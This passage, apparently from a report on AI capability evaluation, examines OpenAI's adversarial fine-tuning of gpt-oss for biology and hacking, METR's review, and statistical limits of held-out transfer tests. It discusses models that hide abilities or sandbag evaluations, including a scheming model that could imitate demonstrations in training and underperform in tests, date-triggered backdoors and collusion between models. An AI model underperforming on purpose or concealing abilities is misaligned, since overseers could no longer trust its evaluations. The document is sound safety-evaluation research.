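This conclusion needs a stronger bound than the one in the dominance argument. Let A be the set of models that an attacker with a given budget could train from the original weights θ₀. OpenAI's fine-tuned model θ₁ gives an upper bound on the attacker's results only if

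S(θ₁) ≥ max S(θ, p), taken over all θ in A and all p in P.

This inequality implies the earlier one because the original model is a member of A. It also covers abilities that the original model lacks but an attacker could teach it. A developer about to publish the weights can't ignore those abilities, though an evaluator who only wants to know what prompting can elicit may do so.

### The assumed attacker and the biology data

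Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for RL, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. The researchers simulated this attacker using the RL system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

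For biology, OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The company then combined web search practice with training on biology data: public question sets on biology, chemistry and laboratory work; internal sets on chemistry and on practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down; and artificial exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

They tested the result on four sets of questions. One covers tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in multiple-choice form, and another asks for long answers about creating biological threats. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench both ask what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The paper's charts give these scores:

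| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long answers | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss | 68.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Refusals removed | 67.0% | 62.5% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4% | 66.9% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| The same, with extra biology data | 75.7% | 71.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% | 32.2% |
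| Human expert baseline | 80% | 20% | 54% | 36.4% |

The model scored zero on long answers because it refused to give them, not because it lacked the knowledge. Removing refusals produced most of the gain on that test, and browsing produced most of the gain in tacit knowledge. The extra biology data, which is what an elicitation set would normally contain, added 0.3 to 4.6 points. Wallace and colleagues also attribute most of the improvement to browsing and the removal of refusals.

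More training did not always raise the model's score. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On 101 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the model scored 42.2% with only its refusals removed and 36.4% after all the training. The difference is about six questions and may be due to chance, but it is another reason to keep the higher score for each test.

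### METR's review and ProtocolQA

OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise the method before it ran the final experiments. One of them was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR saw an early draft with results from another model (o4-mini), a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of the tests. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

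Three of the urgent ones concerned ProtocolQA. OpenAI's version of this test has 108 questions. Each describes the result of carrying out a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience supplied the human scores. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a median of 42% and a "consensus" score of 54%, while Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% as the 80th percentile.

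METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3, an earlier OpenAI model close to the High threshold, had not beaten the expert baseline. Whether OpenAI classed a new model as High might therefore depend heavily on this one score, and getting a low score only because of poor elicitation would be a serious mistake.

METR recommended fine-tuning on biology data more analogous to ProtocolQA. OpenAI responded by having o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and training gpt-oss to find them. Wallace and colleagues say they did this because, in their own early results, the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging procedures.

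METR also asked OpenAI to check the test itself. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. OpenAI also confirmed that the model never refused these questions, so refusals do not explain low scores. It then added TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote down procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. After review, 52 procedures remained, with three questions on each.

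The additional training raised the ProtocolQA score from 25.6% to 28.2%, a gain of about three questions. The table doesn't separate the effect of the planted errors from that of the other biology data, so the errors alone may have contributed even less. The final score was only 1.7 points above the original model's, 14 points below the median expert's and 26 below the consensus.

### Why the score stayed low

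The model may lack the ability. Debugging a procedure requires knowing what each step does and what happens when someone gets it wrong, and a few weeks of RL may not teach it much of that. OpenAI had also removed some hazardous material from the original training data and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. But this seems to have made little difference, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction.

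If the released model lacks the ability, 28% may be a fair estimate of what prompts could get from it, but it wouldn't measure what an attacker could teach the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and that further training on large amounts of text, including the documents OpenAI filtered out, might achieve more than RL did.

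The new data may instead have been too narrow. Finding an error that o3 planted differs from explaining why an experiment failed. A planted error may stand out as an odd number or a step in the wrong order, and a model can learn to notice such things without learning to reason back from a result to its cause. The examples also all came from o3, which itself scored only 39.2% on ProtocolQA, and may have left out kinds of mistakes that o3 cannot generate. This would resemble the Sokoban experiments, where thousands of examples shared one feature that the model could exploit.

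TroubleshootingBench gives some indication of how far the training carried over, because its procedures and errors came from people. The score rose by only 1.1 points, which could mean that the model learned narrowly. It could equally mean that the model lacks the ability, since ProtocolQA hardly improved either.

Or the data may have had too few examples. Wallace and colleagues describe it as relatively small in scale and incomplete in the skills it covered. OpenAI had asked METR to propose only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 business days with obtainable data. This limit would have excluded, for instance, paying laboratories to document several thousand failed experiments. OpenAI did collect expert-written errors for TroubleshootingBench, but used them for testing, not training.

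The paper omits two measurements that would help to separate these explanations. The first is the model's score on new procedures with errors planted by o3. If that score was high while the ProtocolQA score was low, the model had learned to find o3's planted errors but not the wider skill. The second is how the ProtocolQA score changed with the number of planted errors the model was trained on. If the score was still rising at the end, more data would probably have raised it further. If it had levelled off early, more data of the same kind probably would not have helped.

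o3 scored 11 points higher than gpt-oss on ProtocolQA, even though only gpt-oss had the extra biology training. Something other than this dataset therefore explains much of the difference between the two models. The comparison doesn't show how much better gpt-oss could have become with broader data.

### Hacking challenges from easy to hard

The hacking experiment separates training from testing more clearly. Wallace and colleagues used "capture the flag" challenges from public competitions. An in-house expert had sorted the challenges by the skill required.

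| Tasks | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges (264) | Training | No scores reported after training |
| Cybench, a public set of challenges | Deciding when to stop training | Not a final test |
| Professional challenges | Final test | Slight gain, within the margin of error; 3 points below o3 |
| Five simulated networks | Final test | 0% for every model without hints |

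The researchers removed Cybench challenges that also appeared in their other sets. They gave the model a terminal with hacking tools and a web browser, and blocked sites that contained solutions. They used Cybench to choose the stopping point, so they did not have to look at the professional challenges for this. Several of the experiments on Sokoban and password-locked models lacked this precaution.

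The professional challenges test whether practice on easier problems carries over to harder ones, but not whether it carries over between kinds of skill, because cryptography, web attacks and program analysis occur at every level. The simulated networks differ more from the practice problems, because each requires a chain of actions, whereas a challenge usually involves finding a single hidden text. In the hardest network, the model has to break into an online shop, find login details and move between several machines.

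A score of 0% on the networks both before and after training is weak evidence about transfer, because the model may have gained nothing or may have got several steps further and still failed to finish. A score for partial progress could have distinguished these cases. OpenAI's paper implies that some models succeeded with hints, but its model card says that none did.

The missing scores on the training challenges matter for the same reason. The researchers left them out because a model's score on problems it has practised doesn't measure its skill. But without a score on new collegiate challenges, we can't tell whether training improved the model at that level but the improvement didn't carry over, or whether training hardly improved it at all. Oak's results in the auditing game were easier to interpret because that study measured both.

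Wallace and colleagues favour the second explanation. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, writing badly formed commands, ignoring hints and abandoning promising approaches, which have little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on general work with tools, so the researchers were not surprised that 264 more exercises changed little.

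Those failures are mostly poor habits. Training on office tasks improved a Qwen model's programming, apparently by improving similar habits, so a narrow set of hacking exercises may have been the wrong data to fix them. Long, varied general training might have done more, although OpenAI had already given the model such training.

The researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, both as written and after gpt-oss had reworded them in its own style. In another method, the model proposed several next steps and chose among them. No alternative added more than four percentage points.

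Finally, they estimated what an attacker could gain by trying again and again. They fitted the formula

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)),

where pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in k attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. If attempts were independent, α would be 1. On the professional challenges, the fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts. OpenAI's reported scores allow 12. Hundreds of attempts would be conspicuous against a live network, but an attacker searching open-source code for flaws in private could afford them, and for that attacker the reported score is too low.

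### How far the evidence supports the decision

There is a good case for OpenAI's conclusion. Few attackers could match its training system or its staff, and it tried several methods that failed in similar ways. The model had already been through broad RL, which leaves less for a narrow dataset to bring out than there would be in a model fresh from its original training. On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned model also fell short of o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High capability. On SecureBio's tests, the two models did about equally well on average. (The paper's text puts gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but the model card and the scores in the table put o3 ahead.)

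The claim that the release would add little to existing risks is even better supported. On most of the biology tests, at least one of three other open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any such training. Fine-tuning them too would probably have narrowed the gap or reversed it. Even if OpenAI's training data were too narrow, an attacker with better data could also use it to fine-tune those models.

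The comparison with o3 is less reassuring about the absolute level of danger, because it depends on the judgement that o3 was below the threshold. In a post on the model's biology results, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts the chance that gpt-oss will in retrospect seem to have met the High threshold in biology at perhaps 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. He calls the elicitation reasonable for low or moderate effort, meaning that OpenAI did not run a research programme on how to draw out biological abilities. He still tentatively supported the release.

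METR reviewed OpenAI's method. It did not endorse the conclusion either, and had not been asked to. Nor did it assess the model's overall abilities or whether its weights should be published. The scope excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which others could use without paying for the training. In the inequality, such a company would add to A models that OpenAI's experiment was not meant to cover.

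METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, though it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High capability. It had urged OpenAI to publish clear criteria, including which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. METR therefore counted five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and this one as partly addressed. An outsider can see that 28.2% is well below 54%, but can't work out how large an underestimate would have changed the decision. If the threshold on ProtocolQA were the median expert's 42%, for example, narrow data would have had to lower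 the score by about 14 points.

OpenAI's descriptions of the scores are not quite consistent. In the model card, OpenAI says the biology tests were designed to show the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but calls the hacking results likely lower bounds because better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially. The biology results are likely lower bounds too, because Wallace and colleagues used simple tools throughout. They list the limited size and diversity of their training data first among the reasons they might have fallen short of the model's maximum.

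### Fine-tuning for particular dangers elsewhere

The gpt-oss experiment appears unusual. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. The technical reports for most such models include no tests of the model with modified weights, and the field has no standard procedure for such tests. Developers may have run tests that they did not publish.

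OpenAI says that an assessment of an open release should cover changes a malicious party could feasibly make to the model, "including by fine-tuning". The case for testing fine-tuned versions is less obvious when users can reach a model only through a company's service, because the company can monitor them and withdraw the model. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that developers should still test versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, since otherwise they underestimate the risk. When the post appeared, before the release of gpt-oss, only OpenAI had committed to such testing, and the author found limited evidence that it was doing it. One commenter recalled that people setting up tests for dangerous capabilities in 2022 had all expected fine-tuning to become part of them.

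Whether a developer needs an upper bound also depends on what it wants to claim. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, and a developer that makes this assumption and adds safeguards doesn't have to prove that the model lacks that capability. Hacking tests of newer models can set a lower bound high enough to show that a model is dangerous, without any special training. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level challenges in 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives that model an average success rate of 100% in simulated network attacks. Fine-tuning matters most when a developer wants to conclude that a model is *not* dangerous enough to need safeguards, and few safeguards are available for open weights.

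Another reason to fine-tune is that a model trained not to refuse can attempt every question in an evaluation. In a later biology evaluation by SecureBio, two of the comparison models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some tests. The evaluators corrected for this by looking at the questions the models did answer, but those may be easier or harder than the rest.

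There is little guidance on how broad the training data should be. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which the contents of the fine-tuning dataset strongly affected how well an attack on a model's safeguards worked. They add that nobody yet knows which combinations of data, training method and settings an evaluator needs to try. It is also unclear how hard it would be for attackers to get good data. If getting data is their main obstacle, a developer's narrow dataset may be close to what an attacker would have. But a state laboratory or a company with years of private records could have far broader data than OpenAI assembled for gpt-oss.

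## Splitting tasks into families: what a transfer test can show

Evaluators often lack good demonstrations for the tasks that worry them most, so they have to train on other tasks and hope the improvement carries over. A transfer test estimates how well this works. Evaluators sort tasks into families by skill, format or subject, fine-tune the model on some families and measure how its performance changes on the rest. What they can conclude depends mainly on how many families they hold out and how they choose them.

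### Clymer's conditions

According to Joshua Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by Redwood Research, a developer would have to argue two things before trusting such training. The first is that any underperformance plausible on the test tasks is also likely on the training tasks. The second is that training would remove it, which requires that underperforming lowers the model's reward or raises its loss, and that the training algorithm responds by eliminating the underperformance.

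Clymer calls underperformance unconcentrated if a model that shows it in the evaluation would probably show it in training too. A general reluctance to help with harmful tasks is probably unconcentrated, because a few dangerous tasks in the training data would bring it out. Underperformance on only a few strategically important tasks is concentrated, and training can easily miss it. In the auditing game, Cedar's underperformance was unconcentrated and Oak's was concentrated.

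The conditions fit most of the experiments on hidden abilities, but they leave two gaps. Training Cedar on tic-tac-toe raised its score on that game but did not help on other tasks, so a better training score doesn't prove that the cause of the underperformance is gone. The conditions also assume that the problem exists before training. Fine-tuning taught the Sokoban models to ignore new instructions, so an evaluator has to check for weaknesses that training introduced.

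Elicitation has two purposes, and Clymer developed these conditions for only one of them. *Human-bounding* elicitation estimates the most that a person could get out of a model, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. *Generalisation-bounding* elicitation estimates how dangerously a model might behave if something in deployment triggers behaviour that the evaluation did not.

OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss was mainly human-bounding. Clymer thinks human-bounding is fairly simple to judge if the deployment stays fixed, because it only requires comparing the evaluators' labour and skill with the attackers'. For example, a hundred full-time contractors probably have more labour and skill than the lone terrorists they stand in for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly asks for as much effort as a motivated bad actor would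 make. It adds that further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort is an open question.

Contractors can't stand in for an unknown input that changes a model's behaviour, so generalisation-bounding needs an argument about what training removes. Narrow data can also undermine human-bounding, because a large team with demonstrations from one family of tasks may do worse than a single attacker with demonstrations from another.

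### Ten dangerous tasks, split five and five

In Clymer's example of ten dangerous tasks, the developer randomly picks five for training and keeps five for testing. If the model underperforms only on colluding with another model, there is a 1 in 2 chance that this task is kept for testing and the model is never trained on it. The developer may then wrongly conclude that the model can't collude.

A complete miss becomes less likely as the number of affected tasks grows. If k of the ten tasks are affected, the chance that all of them land in the test half is

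C(10 − k, 5) / C(10, 5),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Affected tasks | Chance that training includes none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

These odds are reassuring only if the affected tasks share a cause, as the subjects in the password-locked models apparently did. If each task has its own cause, the affected tasks in the test half, on average half of all affected tasks, stay uncorrected.

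Writing a thousand questions for each task would not change the odds, because the developer assigns whole tasks to the two halves. The developer could instead split each task's questions between the halves, which would put some collusion questions in training and probably correct the collusion score. A developer who has good demonstrations for all ten tasks and only wants to score those ten should do this. But the result would give no information about an eleventh task for which nobody has demonstrations, while holding out whole tasks could.

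Clymer concludes that when samples are limited, a developer should ask directly whether the model might underperform in training, instead of relying on a random split. This is sensible, but it replaces a calculation with a judgement about the model, which may be hard to check.

### Why families are the sample size

A random split does support a calculation if there are enough families. Count a held-out family as a failure if, after training on other families, the model scores more than some fixed margin below what it can do there. Suppose that training would fail on a proportion q of all the families the evaluator cares about. The chance of seeing no failures in n randomly drawn families is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

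q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Held-out families, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An evaluator who tests five families and sees no failures can't rule out that training would fail on nearly half of all families. With ten families, the upper limit on the failure rate is 26% if training fails on none of them and 39% if it fails on one.

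If each of the five families contains 1,000 questions, treating all 5,000 as independent would give a limit of 0.06%. That is far too low, because a model's results on questions in the same family tend to be similar. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. The 5,000 questions are equivalent to about ten independent ones if ρ = 0.5, and to five if ρ = 1.

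The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The evaluator draws the families at random from the population of interest. In practice, evaluators tend to choose tasks that are easy to write and score, and training may work better on those.
- The families succeed or fail independently. Two families that use the same tools and answer format may count as little more than one.
- The evaluator trains one model and tests it on all n families. Leaving out each family in turn produces n models with overlapping training data, so their results are not independent.
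- The evaluator can recognise a failure, which requires knowing what the model could have scored.

Even if all of these hold, the limit applies only to how often training fails, not to which tasks it fails on. A failure rate below 5% is not very reassuring if the failures include collusion, and a model that underperforms strategically would not pick those tasks at random.

### Holding out whole families, from FLAN onwards

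Researchers developed this design to make models better at following instructions, not to establish the limits of what they can do. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) sorted 62 language datasets into twelve clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included nothing from its cluster. It also excluded closely related clusters from training, so a model tested on whether one sentence implies another had not been trained to recognise paraphrases.

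"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" describes an experiment in which FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters, was trained on between one and seven clusters of tasks and tested on three others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with nearly every cluster added and had not levelled off at seven. The clusters with the most datasets were added first, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more clusters from that of more datasets. The same kind of training made models with eight billion parameters or fewer worse at the held-out tasks, so broad training data do not guarantee that a fine-tuned model will beat the original.

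Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) extended the design to 1,616 tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. They held out twelve categories and trained on up to 757 English tasks from the others. Each time they doubled the number of training tasks, the held-out score rose by about the same amount. Using more than 64 examples per task brought almost no benefit.

They also estimated a ceiling by fine-tuning a model of the same size on 1,000 examples of each test task. On a 0 to 100 scale of overlap with reference answers, the model without instruction training scored 30.2, the model trained on other tasks scored 62.0, and the model trained on the test tasks scored 74.3. Training on hundreds of other tasks closed about 72% of the gap between the lowest score and the ceiling. Part of the remaining 28% may come from teaching the model something new, since 1,000 examples are enough for it to learn how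 a particular dataset words its answers.

*OPT-IML* (2022) tested transfer at three levels: new examples of trained tasks, new tasks from trained clusters, and tasks from clusters left out of training. Increasing the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,024 improved results on new tasks in both trained and untrained clusters, but made no difference on trained tasks. An evaluator who tested only new examples of trained tasks would have seen no benefit from the broader data. Adding clusters had a less consistent effect, perhaps because the first four already included 673 tasks. It improved results when the prompt contained no examples but tended to lower them when the prompt contained five.

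Work in 2025 and 2026 has extended these findings to reinforcement learning and tool use, with better control over the amount of data. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 programs that each generate unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku, and check the answers. They held out 50 programs at random and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the rest. For all four models, accuracy on problems from the held-out programs rose with each increase in the number of training programs. A single program could already generate as many problems as the training needed, so more data from it could not substitute for more programs.

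Fifty random families is close to the number that a 5% limit requires. However, Zeng and colleagues report average accuracy, not the number of families on which transfer failed, and an average can rise even if some families don't improve. The researchers also drew the families from programs they had written themselves, so the results may not apply to tasks that a program can't generate or check.

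*DIVE* (2026) compares variety with quantity in the data used to train models to use tools. Spreading 12,000 examples across four domains instead of one did more for results on unfamiliar tools than quadrupling the number of examples of one kind. The extra examples mainly improved the routines the model had already practised. *Forge* (2026) makes a similar claim for optimisation problems, but its evidence is weak. Training on ten tasks gave an average score of 53.6 on other kinds of test, compared with 53.0 for training on three tasks with more data each.

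Fine-tuning on too few kinds of task could make an evaluation underestimate a model's hacking ability. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on different shares of a collection of hacking challenges. On Intercode CTF, the model scored 60.4% before training, 58.2% after training on a tenth of the challenges and 73.6% after training on all of them. An evaluator with only the smallest set would have underestimated what an attacker with the full set could achieve by at least 15 points. The number of examples grew along with the number of challenges, though, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

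The range of the families matters as well as their number. Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks for their small transformers, from 4 to 2,048. Even with many tasks, the transformers did not do well outside the training range if the tasks were too similar. A robotics study, *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), recommends varying whatever the robot will have to generalise over. More scenes with one object helped most with new scenes, though variety in objects was more useful overall. Twenty families that all use the same equipment are therefore a poor choice for an evaluator who wants to draw a conclusion about unfamiliar laboratory equipment.

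### Measuring how much of an ability came out

A rising score on held-out tasks shows that training transfers, but not how far the model remains below its ability. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, proposed a measure for this. They fine-tuned LLaMA models to judge which of two answers follows an instruction better, using one kind of instruction as the source and another as the target. They defined elicitation as the share answered correctly among the items the model is capable of answering, and estimated it as

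El = S / T,

where S is accuracy on the target after training on the source, and T is accuracy on the target after training on the target itself. They took T from the best of several methods and used no more than 650 examples, so that the training would be less likely to teach new skills.

After training on Python programming questions, a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters chose the right answer to 84% of US history questions, which gave an elicitation score of 87%. This sounds better than it is. With only two answers to choose from, random guessing would have scored about 52% on the same measure. Clymer and colleagues therefore also calculated differential elicitation,

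DE = (S − Z) / T,

where Z is the score without fine-tuning. On 15 difficult combinations of source and target, the usual method of fine-tuning averaged only 4%, and the best alternative 12%. Matching T everywhere would have given 48%. The researchers selected these 15 from 69 combinations partly because fine-tuning did badly on them, so an evaluator can't use them to estimate how often transfer fails in general.

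The results also show that the outcome of a transfer test depends heavily on how the evaluator divides the tasks. Transfer between subjects such as programming and history looked good, but models trained on ordinary instructions preferred disobedient answers when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. An evaluator who divided the tasks only by subject would have missed this.

T itself can be too high if training on the target teaches the model a skill. A seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached 99% on hard ordering puzzles after fine-tuning, which Clymer and colleagues considered suspiciously good. T can also be too low if the target is hard to learn by itself. *InternBootcamp* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model made no progress on three tasks when trained with RL on each one alone, but improved substantially on all three when trained on a mixture of 512 tasks. An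 evaluator who had trained the model on any of those three tasks alone would have underestimated it, even though the training data matched the test.

### Reading a table of transfer

The scores below are invented for a case where there are good demonstrations for task families A, B and C and none for D. Each row is a separate training run from the same original model.

| Training data | A | B | C | D |
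|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, best known prompt | 40% | 35% | 45% | 12% |
| Family A | 75% | 68% | 46% | 12% |
| Family B | 71% | 72% | 44% | 13% |
| Family C | 42% | 29% | 80% | 12% |
| Families A, B and C | 76% | 73% | 81% | 14% |

For training on family i and testing on family j, the share of the available improvement that transfers is

E(i → j) = [S_j(θᵢ) − S_j(θ₀)] / [S_j(θⱼ) − S_j(θ₀)],

where θ₀ is the original model and θᵢ the model trained on family i. From A to B, this is (68 − 35) / (72 − 35), or 89%. From A to C, it is (46 − 45) / (80 − 45), or about 3%. A and B probably share whatever training corrected, while C needs its own demonstrations. For the sample-size calculation, A and B should therefore count as little more than one family.

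Training on C lowered the score on B from 35% to 29%, so an evaluator who has demonstrations only for C should report the untrained model's 35%.

Family D is hard to interpret because its score stays between 12% and 14% whatever the training data. The model may lack the ability, or it may have an ability that training on other families doesn't bring out, as with C. Without demonstrations for C, its column would have contained only scores from 44% to 46%, and an evaluator might have concluded that this was the model's limit, when the real figure was at least 80%.

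More questions from D would make the 14% estimate more precise but wouldn't explain why the score is low. Good demonstrations from D would be more informative. If a handful of them raised the score sharply, the model probably had the ability already. If many had no effect, the model may lack the ability, though the demonstrations or the training set-up could still be at fault. Without demonstrations, an evaluator can test the component skills, such as whether the model knows the relevant facts and can complete each step separately. If it succeeds on all of them, the low score may understate what it can do.

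Another approach is to test the method on models with known hidden abilities, such as password-locked ones. Clymer recommends such stress tests with several kinds of underperformance, but points out that people can only hide an ability they can already observe. The tests therefore can't include abilities that no method has yet brought out.

Filling in a large table requires many training runs, and using smaller models may reduce the computation needed. Across all 69 combinations in GENIES, accuracy after transfer in models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters correlated with accuracy in the 30-billion-parameter model at 0.74, 0.90 and 0.95, respectively. The largest of these models is only ten times the size of the smallest, so the pattern may not extend to much larger ones.

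### Teaching or eliciting

Overlap between the training and test tasks makes training more likely to correct any underperformance on the test, but it may also teach the model the task. Clymer gives the example of testing whether a model could evade safety testing by behaving harmfully only when it sees the date "2024". Training directly on this behavior could probably teach it even to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so success would be weak evidence that the model had the ability before training. The evaluator can reduce the overlap, but then the model may underperform only on the test tasks, which the training doesn't cover.

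How much this dilemma matters depends on the purpose of the elicitation. In human-bounding elicitation, an attacker could also teach the model, so the evaluator should usually include as much overlap as an attacker could achieve. In generalisation-bounding elicitation, teaching the model a skill loosens the upper bound, and the bound is useless if every model appears dangerous after training.

Reducing the overlap also has limits, because with long answers the training and test data differ even when the tasks are identical. During supervised fine-tuning, the model sees text that somebody else wrote, while in the test it continues its own. Clymer cites Fabien Roger's argument that a scheming model could notice this difference, imitate the demonstrations faithfully in training, and underperform in the test. One remedy would be for people to take over the model's answers at irregular points,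 so that it can't predict whose words come next.

The training method alone doesn't show whether training taught a model an ability or elicited one it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own, while RL that keeps the model close to its original state may only make existing behaviour more common.

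The speed of learning is a better clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much usable information training takes from its examples:

EDL = Σ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)], summed over the training examples i.

Here ℓ is the loss on an example just before the model trains on it, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples. In an invented yes-or-no task, the loss starts at 1 bit per answer and ends at 0.1. If it stays near 1 for ten examples and then drops to 0.1, the total is about 9 bits. If it falls steadily over 500 examples, the total is about 225 bits. A large improvement from very little information suggests that the model already had the ability.

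The measure has drawbacks for a transfer test. Donoway and colleagues support it with proofs and toy models, and they note that learning the answer format also produces a quick early drop. The new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, so the total describes the families in training, not the held-out ones. What a model learns about rare inputs adds little to the total, so a small but dangerous family would hardly affect it.

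Kane and colleagues train only a random share of a model's weights, and as a control they repeat the procedure on models of similar size that they believe lack the hidden behaviour. An evaluator could use the same kind of control when testing for an ability. If the same few examples improve the suspect model much more than the control models, it is less likely that the examples taught the ability.

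Adding a few examples from the held-out family may be a reasonable compromise. When Clymer and colleagues replaced 6 of 650 training examples with examples from the target family, the results changed completely for some combinations, including a test of whether the model prefers answers that pander to the user. Six examples can teach little, so the model could probably already make the distinction. But models trained on data in which the better answer was always shorter still favoured short answers even when a tenth of the training examples came from a set in which the better answer was longer.
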